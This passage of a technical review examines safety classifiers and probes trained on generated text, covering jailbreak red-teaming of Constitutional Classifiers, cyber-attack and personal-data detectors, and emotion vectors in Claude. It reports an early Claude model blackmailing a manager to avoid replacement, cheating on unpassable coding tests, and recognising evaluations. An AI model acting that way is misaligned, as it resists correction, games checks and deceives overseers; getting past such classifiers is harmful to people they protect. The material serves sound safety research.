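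Sharma and colleagues' advice matches several findings about smaller datasets. They recommend removing refusals and off-topic replies, checking that generated attacks produce harmful answers, and leaving borderline requests out of the "harmless" examples. Low-quality attack examples could make a classifier worse. Classifiers generally improved with size, more training text and more types of rewriting, but the researchers note that they didn't test all of their advice in controlled experiments.

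### Detection and refusals in the first systems

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was far too strict to deploy.

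To improve the classifiers, the researchers expanded the list of harmless categories, added more types of rewriting and adjusted the thresholds. They also used a smaller model to reduce the cost. The new classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same Claude model without them, and increased computing costs by 23.7%.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, where a classifier for chemical weapons is most likely to give false alarms.

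The refusal figures come from conversations with real users, but the detection figures come from jailbreak attempts that the researchers generated from ten chosen questions. Some attempts used types of rewriting absent from the training data, which makes the test harder, but the questions were still about the subject that the constitution describes. The researchers also used their jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, so the 95% figure could be slightly too high.

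Prompts written by the people who attacked the prototype are better evidence about human-written text. In a sample of these prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only the usual safety training, and 0.5% succeeded when the model also had the prototype classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against classifiers built with the improved method, which refused about 1.74% of real traffic. But these attackers had no chance to adapt to the improved version.

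Anthropic's research summary *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants in a public demonstration in February 2025 got past at least one of eight questions, after an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A high score on a fixed set of generated attacks therefore doesn't show that a classifier can withstand people who keep trying.

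### Reusing the data for cheaper detectors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) used an early version of the same training data to build detectors that need less compute. That version contained about 70,000 generated prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The harmful test examples were about 4,000 generated prompts and 2,500 that people had written while attacking the earlier classifiers.

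A linear probe that smoothed its token scores and took the highest did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked about as well as a separate classifier that added 25% to computing costs. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, at 0.6%. (The researchers chose illustrative costs for the probes and the retrained layer, to keep details of the models confidential.)

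Loss on held-out generated text, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the labels, was a poor guide for choosing among these detectors. It was much higher for models with only a few retrained layers than for fully retrained models that did equally well on the final test. Someone who chose the detector with the lowest loss could have rejected one of the best options that need little compute. The researchers suggest that detectors built on a larger model work better on unfamiliar text, which a test on familiar text can't measure.

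The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were trying to defeat classifiers other than the new detectors. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that these detectors might do worse against people who attack them directly.

### The 2026 system on live traffic

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combined a probe with a separate classifier. The probe scores every exchange between a user and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the final score combines the two:

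final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The generated training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe has to work while the model is still writing its reply. The beginning of a harmful exchange may be perfectly harmless, so training the probe to flag every token in it would be a mistake. Instead, training averages the scores over 16 tokens and weights each position t by

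w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z_s) over all positions s)

Here z_t is the averaged score before the sigmoid. A position with a score of 2 gets about 55 times as much weight as one with a score of −2. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening low with almost no penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part high. In harmless exchanges, the same weighting heavily penalises a high score at any position.

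On about 7,000 exchanges from people who tried to get dangerous information, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not improve it. The test included only people whose exchanges had never entered the classifiers' training data, which suggests that the training data included other people's exchanges. If so, the results don't measure how well training on generated text alone works.

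The paper compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets more than five of eight target questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give:

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
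| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the last system takes about 40 times less compute to run than the single classifier for the whole exchange. The evidence that it is safer than the first system is weaker, because the two had only 14 vulnerabilities between them. If they were equally hard to break, the last system would still account for no more than one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between tests.

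The paper contrasts the last system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But in the table, the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the last one. The newest design therefore doesn't explain most of the fall from 0.38%.

The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic without affecting users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would examine about 55,000 and the system would flag about 500. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful ones the system missed.

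Reading random samples would not easily reveal the misses. If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful and the detector misses all of them, a reviewer who reads 3,000 unflagged exchanges has about a 74% chance of finding none. For such rare behaviour, attacks by hired testers may be the only practical way to estimate the detection rate, even though testers don't behave exactly like real attackers.

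### Why the Gemini probes needed varied training text

The Gemini probes that detect requests for help with cyber attacks relied much less on generated text. Kramár and colleagues list 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled, 1,206 harmless prompts, mostly unrelated to security, and 41 generated conversations that became malicious over several turns. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether generated text can replace real text, but they show what happens when a type of text is missing from training.

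The first four columns of figures give the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last gives the share of very long harmless prompts that it wrongly flagged:

| Detector | Short attacks | Very long attacks | Several turns | Attacks rewritten by Gemini | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
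| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Highest-token probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The attention probe averages over tokens with learned weights. Adding long prompts to its training text helped much less with other types of attack than with long attacks, so training on one missing type of text can't be relied on to fix failures on the others.

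A different probe design solved the length problem without training on long prompts, which would have taken more compute. The rolling-window probe averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens no longer dilute the signal from a short attack.

A probe that used the single highest token score caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Testing only on attacks would not have revealed these false alarms. Longer prompts give such a rule more chances to make a mistake. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, but a 900,000-token prompt would do so 59% of the time.

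No detector did best on every type of text. The researchers chose the rolling-window probe and used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. This combination had a lower overall error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. The overall error weights false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a company with different priorities might prefer another design.

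The harmless test prompts included real traffic from a different Google product than the training traffic, so they were a good test for false alarms. The attacks were less realistic. Experts selected the short ones, a program made the long ones by combining attack requests with large amounts of code, and a model generated the conversations with several turns. Google used the findings when it added probes to Gemini, but the paper gives no detection or refusal rates for the live system.

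### Rakuten's detector for personal data

Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing the messages further. Training detectors on real messages would have meant using customers' personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies instead trained the detectors entirely on generated messages in English and Japanese. Goodfire had no access to the real messages.

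The detectors use activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which runs alongside the model that answers the user. They label each token as one of the four types of personal data or as none. The companies tested them on three sets: generated messages like the training text, a mixture that included generated messages closer to Rakuten's formats and proportions, and real messages. If a detector already fails on the mixture, the formatting or the proportions of each type are probably part of the problem.

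Ordinary probes lost much of their performance on real messages. Probes that used features from a sparse autoencoder lost less, and Rakuten deployed one of these. Tyagi and Heimersheim had also found that such probes kept benefiting from generated spam emails when other probes didn't. Goodfire notes that several earlier studies found no such advantage, and suggests that working in Japanese or having to label individual tokens might explain the difference.

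A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, found as many items with exactly the right boundaries as the probe did, and more than the probe when the test also accepted answers that covered at least half of an item. Goodfire's main argument for probes is that a company can add new ones cheaply without retraining a model or affecting existing detectors.

Goodfire also reports an F1 score of 96% for the probe, compared with 51% for Llama 3.1 8B when prompted to find the personal data. The article doesn't specify which test set these figures come from, so they may not apply to real messages. It shows the results on real messages only in charts. It also includes no detector trained on real messages, so readers can't tell how much accuracy Rakuten gave up to protect its customers' data.

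The system splits messages into sections of at most 128 tokens, which largely prevents the length problem that affected the Gemini probes. Finding an address rarely requires more context than that. Splitting would be riskier for a concept such as instruction following, where the instruction and the reply may be far apart.

Goodfire sells this kind of technology and wrote the article with its customer, while Anthropic and Google tested their own systems. All three describe some failures, but mostly as steps towards a detector that worked. A company that abandoned a detector because its generated training text was inadequate would have little reason to publish this, so we can't tell from the published cases how often the approach fails.

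## Reading concept directions from generated stories

Rakuten's detector is useful if it finds addresses in real messages, whatever features it relies on. Researchers also use generated text to learn about the model itself, for example whether it represents desperation and whether that representation affects its behavior. Here, a direction that relies on a shortcut is misleading even if it classifies every text correctly.

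Researchers can make four different claims about a concept direction, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction separates the generated texts | Good scores on generated texts about new topics |
| It tracks the concept in human text | High scores where people write about the concept, and lower scores on similar wording without it |
| It affects behaviour | A change in what the model does when researchers add or subtract the direction |
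| It corresponds to a state of the model | Scores that follow the model's own condition, instead of that of whichever character it is reading or writing about |

A study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 bears on all four.

### Building the emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) paired each of 171 emotion words with each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a chef who gets a harsh review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for each pair, 205,200 in total. The researchers told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through actions, body language, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one story for "nervous", a player has paced outside the coach's office for so long that they know every trophy in the display case.

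The researchers then ran the stories back through Claude and calculated a concept direction for each emotion, which they call an *emotion vector*:

1. They averaged the activations over each story's tokens, starting from the 50th, because the opening may not yet reveal the emotion.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the mean across all the emotions.
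4. They removed directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues also varied.

The subtraction in the third step compares each emotion with all the others, so it needs no separate negative class. It removes Claude's usual style and the topics, which all the emotions share, but not details specific to one emotion, such as sweaty palms in stories about nervousness.

The fourth step targets some of what is left. The researchers generated dialogues in which a person asks an AI for help, with no feelings and not even pleasantries. They calculated the principal components of the dialogues' activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most, each at right angles to the others. They kept enough components to explain half of the variance and projected each of them out of every emotion vector, as in the earlier example with text length:

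v ← v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − … − (v·uₖ)uₖ

Here v is the emotion vector and u₁ to uₖ are the components, each scaled to length 1.

Suppose activations had only two numbers and the study covered three emotions, with averages of (8, 4) for desperate, (1, 6) for calm and (0, 2) for sad. The overall mean is (3, 4), so the desperate vector is (5, 0). Three neutral dialogues at (1, 2), (5, 5) and (9, 8) score 5, 25 and 45 on this vector, although none of them contains any desperation. They differ only along the direction (0.8, 0.6), which is therefore u₁. Since v·u₁ is 4, the formula subtracts (3.2, 2.4) and leaves (1.8, −2.4). All three dialogues now score −3, so their differences no longer affect the score.

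This removes only features that vary among neutral dialogues. Descriptions of sweaty palms and pounding hearts are rare in neutral dialogues such as requests for help with code, so their influence probably remains in the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without the fourth step, and that the vectors probably still contain some confounds.

### What the stories' vocabulary explains

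The emotion vectors have a sensible structure. The vector for fear is close to the one for anxiety, and the vector for joy points away from the one for sadness. Across the 45 emotions that had human ratings, the vectors' first principal component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence, or pleasantness, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal, or energy. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this structure as a basic check and don't find it surprising. They think a simple embedding model might show similar structure given the same stories, or even just the emotion words.

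Hollowell tested a version of this idea while repeating the extraction on Gemma-2-27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude write new stories from the original prompt and followed the original steps wherever the paper specified them. At layer 31 of 46, the correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The 95% intervals are wide (0.54 to 0.85 and 0.48 to 0.80) because there were only 45 emotions, and both include the original figures.

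Hollowell nevertheless counts only valence as replicated, because the result for arousal depended on which layers and emotions were analysed. Arousal consistently matched the second component only from layer 27 onwards, and only when the calculation included all the emotions. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. This could explain why another group, which used 27 emotions, found no single component for arousal.

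Hollowell then repeated the calculation without running the model at all. Gemma, like other language models, starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers for each token, its static embedding. Averaging these embeddings over a story ignores the order of the words and the context of each one. Even so, much of the structure was already there:

| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
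| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The model's layers therefore add some information about valence and most of the information about arousal. Similar emotions have similar vectors, but the words in Claude's stories produce most of this pattern by themselves, so it is weak evidence about what the model computes.

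Barenholtz makes a general argument about decoding. Texts about similar things use similar words, and language models learn which words go together, so a probe could recover an emotion, a city's location or a person's date of death from word associations alone, even if the model had no richer representation of any of them. Banning the emotion's name from the stories doesn't prevent this. In one of Claude's stories about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest, and words for such events often appear near "desperate" in ordinary text.

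Barenholtz tested how well word associations alone could identify a story's emotion, using static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The stories came from the Qwen2.5-7B replication described earlier and covered 12 emotions. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in each story, calculated emotion directions from these averages in much the same way as Sofroniew and colleagues, and tested the directions on 188 stories about unfamiliar topics. The mean AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the set of word vectors. The directions identified the correct emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of stories, compared with about 8% for guessing.

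Directions made from the emotion's name alone still reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80. A table of word associations could therefore do as well as a probe that scored 0.85 on such stories.

Language models clearly did better than word vectors in some tests, and Barenholtz doesn't conclude that the models lack richer representations. Word vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, but were much worse at separating pain from intense *positive* experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71. An earlier study reports that activations separated pain from intense positive experiences in all 25 models it tested. Barenholtz recommends reporting a word-vector baseline with every decoding result and examining what kind of advantage the model has over it. In predicting where places are, for instance, most of Llama-2-7B's advantage came from putting them in the right country.

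Even a result that beats this baseline may depend on who wrote the stories. Claude wrote them for both studies, so the studies can't show whether stories by people or another model would give the same vectors. Hollowell concludes that the replication describes how Gemma represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", and leaves testing stories by other writers to future work. In the crossed experiment by van der Ben and colleagues, arousal depended mostly on the writer, which is a reason to doubt that the vectors would be the same.

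### Emotion in text that people wrote

Sofroniew and colleagues used their vectors to score a large collection of documents and chats, and found that the highest-scoring passages matched the intended emotions. When Hollowell did the same with 47,274 documents, many of the highest-scoring passages were emotional, but most of those for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. For example, a patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for both.

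The highest-scoring token was an even worse guide. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors related to joy peaked on the same digit in the same document, part of a placeholder for someone's name. The emotion's name appeared in 148 of the top-scoring documents, but the peak fell on it in only nine. The vectors therefore seem more reliable for finding emotional passages than for locating the emotion within a passage.

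Reading only the top passages also misses emotional passages that score low, which labelled human text would reveal. Barenholtz used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people labelled with 27 emotions, and found that word vectors reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82. Removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered this by only about 0.01. But Barenholtz trained these directions on other comments from the same set, so the test doesn't show whether directions from generated stories transfer to human writing. Scoring the comments with the story-based vectors would test that.

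Sofroniew and colleagues wrote messages in which a user has taken some amount of Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose, and measured the emotion vectors just before Claude's reply. According to a plain-language summary of the study, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell as the dose became dangerous. Vocabulary can't easily explain this, because the prompts differed only in a number. In a similar prompt, changing 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg made no clear difference in the early layers but a large one in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with its context.

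An average of word vectors can't combine a number with its context in this way, and Barenholtz agrees that the baseline can't test such prompts. These prompts are better evidence than the story scores that the concept vectors reflect the meaning of a situation. However, the prompts follow a small number of templates, so they don't show how accurate the concept vectors are on ordinary messages.

### What steering adds

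To test whether Claude uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors to its activations and first measured the effect on its preferences. They had Claude choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and scored each activity using Elo, the rating system used in chess. They then steered Claude with each of 35 vectors while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, these shifts would change an activity's chance of being picked from 50% to 77% and 15%, respectively. The better a vector had predicted Claude's preferences before steering, the more it changed them (r = 0.85).

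The next test was more serious. Claude played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it learned that the manager in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with a strength of 0.05, meaning that the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation:

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
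| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

These rates come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The released version almost never blackmails anyone in this test, partly because it often recognises that it is being tested.

Steering also changed how often Claude cheated on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As steering strength increased from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% with the "desperate" vector and fell from about 65% to 10% with the "calm" vector. In some runs with added desperation, Claude's reasoning read as calm and methodical while it cheated, so the vector did more than make the writing sound agitated.

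These experiments are the best reply to Barenholtz. Word associations can explain why a direction separates stories, but not why adding it to Claude's activations triples the rate of blackmail. The direction must affect something Claude uses to decide what to do. Barenholtz agrees that a word-vector baseline can't explain steering results, and that they are among the most likely places to find evidence about the model itself.

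Steering can't show that the vector is correctly named, though. The stories about desperation are also full of deadlines, threats and last chances, so the vector may partly represent urgency, and urgency alone might lead to cheating. Researchers could test this by steering with a vector from stories about people who are in a hurry but in good spirits. If it had the same effect, "desperate" would be a poor description of the original vector. Two simpler explanations, that any unpleasant emotion or any disturbance to the model makes blackmail more common, look unlikely because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made it *less* common.

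The effect also depends on steering strength. Adding a little of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but adding a lot made it less common, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Testing only one strength could have suggested either that the vector increases blackmail or that it reduces it. In unsteered runs, prompts that led to more blackmail also had higher "desperate" scores, which is consistent with the main result, but there were only six prompts.

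### Good detectors that steer badly

The emotion study used one method for both detection and steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, which were replies that included a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each concept had 144 training examples, and each generated example cost less than $0.00006.

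To measure steering, a judge gave each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
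| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high at steering. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding about truth directions. Sparse autoencoder features showed the same gap. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose better features, the detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a direction affects behaviour.

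The detection scores also need some caution. Gemma, the studied model, wrote the ordinary negative examples, so in training a method could partly learn to tell GPT-4o-mini's writing from Gemma's. The test set included harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used related words in a different sense, and these make the shortcut less useful. Even so, counting words was nearly as accurate as the best methods, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in generated text.

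A low steering score can also mean the direction has the wrong label. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a language model's descriptions of the autoencoder's features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with human text instead. They looked for features active on Stack Exchange posts with a certain tag, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

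Prompting stayed ahead and improved with the new labels too, so some of the gain probably came from simpler concepts. But the features nearly caught up on the part of the score that measures whether the concept appears. Jørgensen and Hansen had filtered the features by their direct effect on the model's output, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference, so features that matched a topic in human posts tended to produce that topic too. The judge may have understated some results, since it sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to replies that were clearly about the concept.

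### Whose emotion the vector represents

A vector that tracks desperation and affects behaviour could still represent the desperation of anyone in the text. In the blackmail test, the score on the "desperate" vector first jumped when Claude read the manager's panicked email about the affair, and rose again when Claude reasoned about its own replacement.

Sofroniew and colleagues examined this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in Claude's reply. Scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with scores just before the reply (r = 0.11). Scores during the reply correlated more strongly with those just before it (r = 0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). The vectors seem to represent whichever emotion matters for the text that comes next, whether that emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character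 or Claude in its role as the assistant.

Generated dialogues gave a similar result. The researchers assigned one emotion to the human and another to the AI, and found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and a separate set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the assistant, and replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave nearly the same directions. Hollowell's replication found the same structure in a base model, which has no assistant role, so the structure alone can't be evidence of how an assistant feels.

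The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character would keep through a conversation, even while talking about something else. They generated dialogues in which characters showed an emotion, hid it or discussed unrelated matters, and trained a probe to recognise 15 emotions. On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. It was most accurate when characters discussed other people and never expressed their own emotion.

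When the researchers ran the probe on ordinary documents, its scores were very low and its top passages contained little emotion. They concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Without this test, the earlier scores would have looked like the discovery of a hidden emotional state. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't find, or the model could recompute the emotion from earlier text when needed.

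Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that these representations help cause and that resemble how a person acts when feeling an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and none of their experiments tests whether it does.
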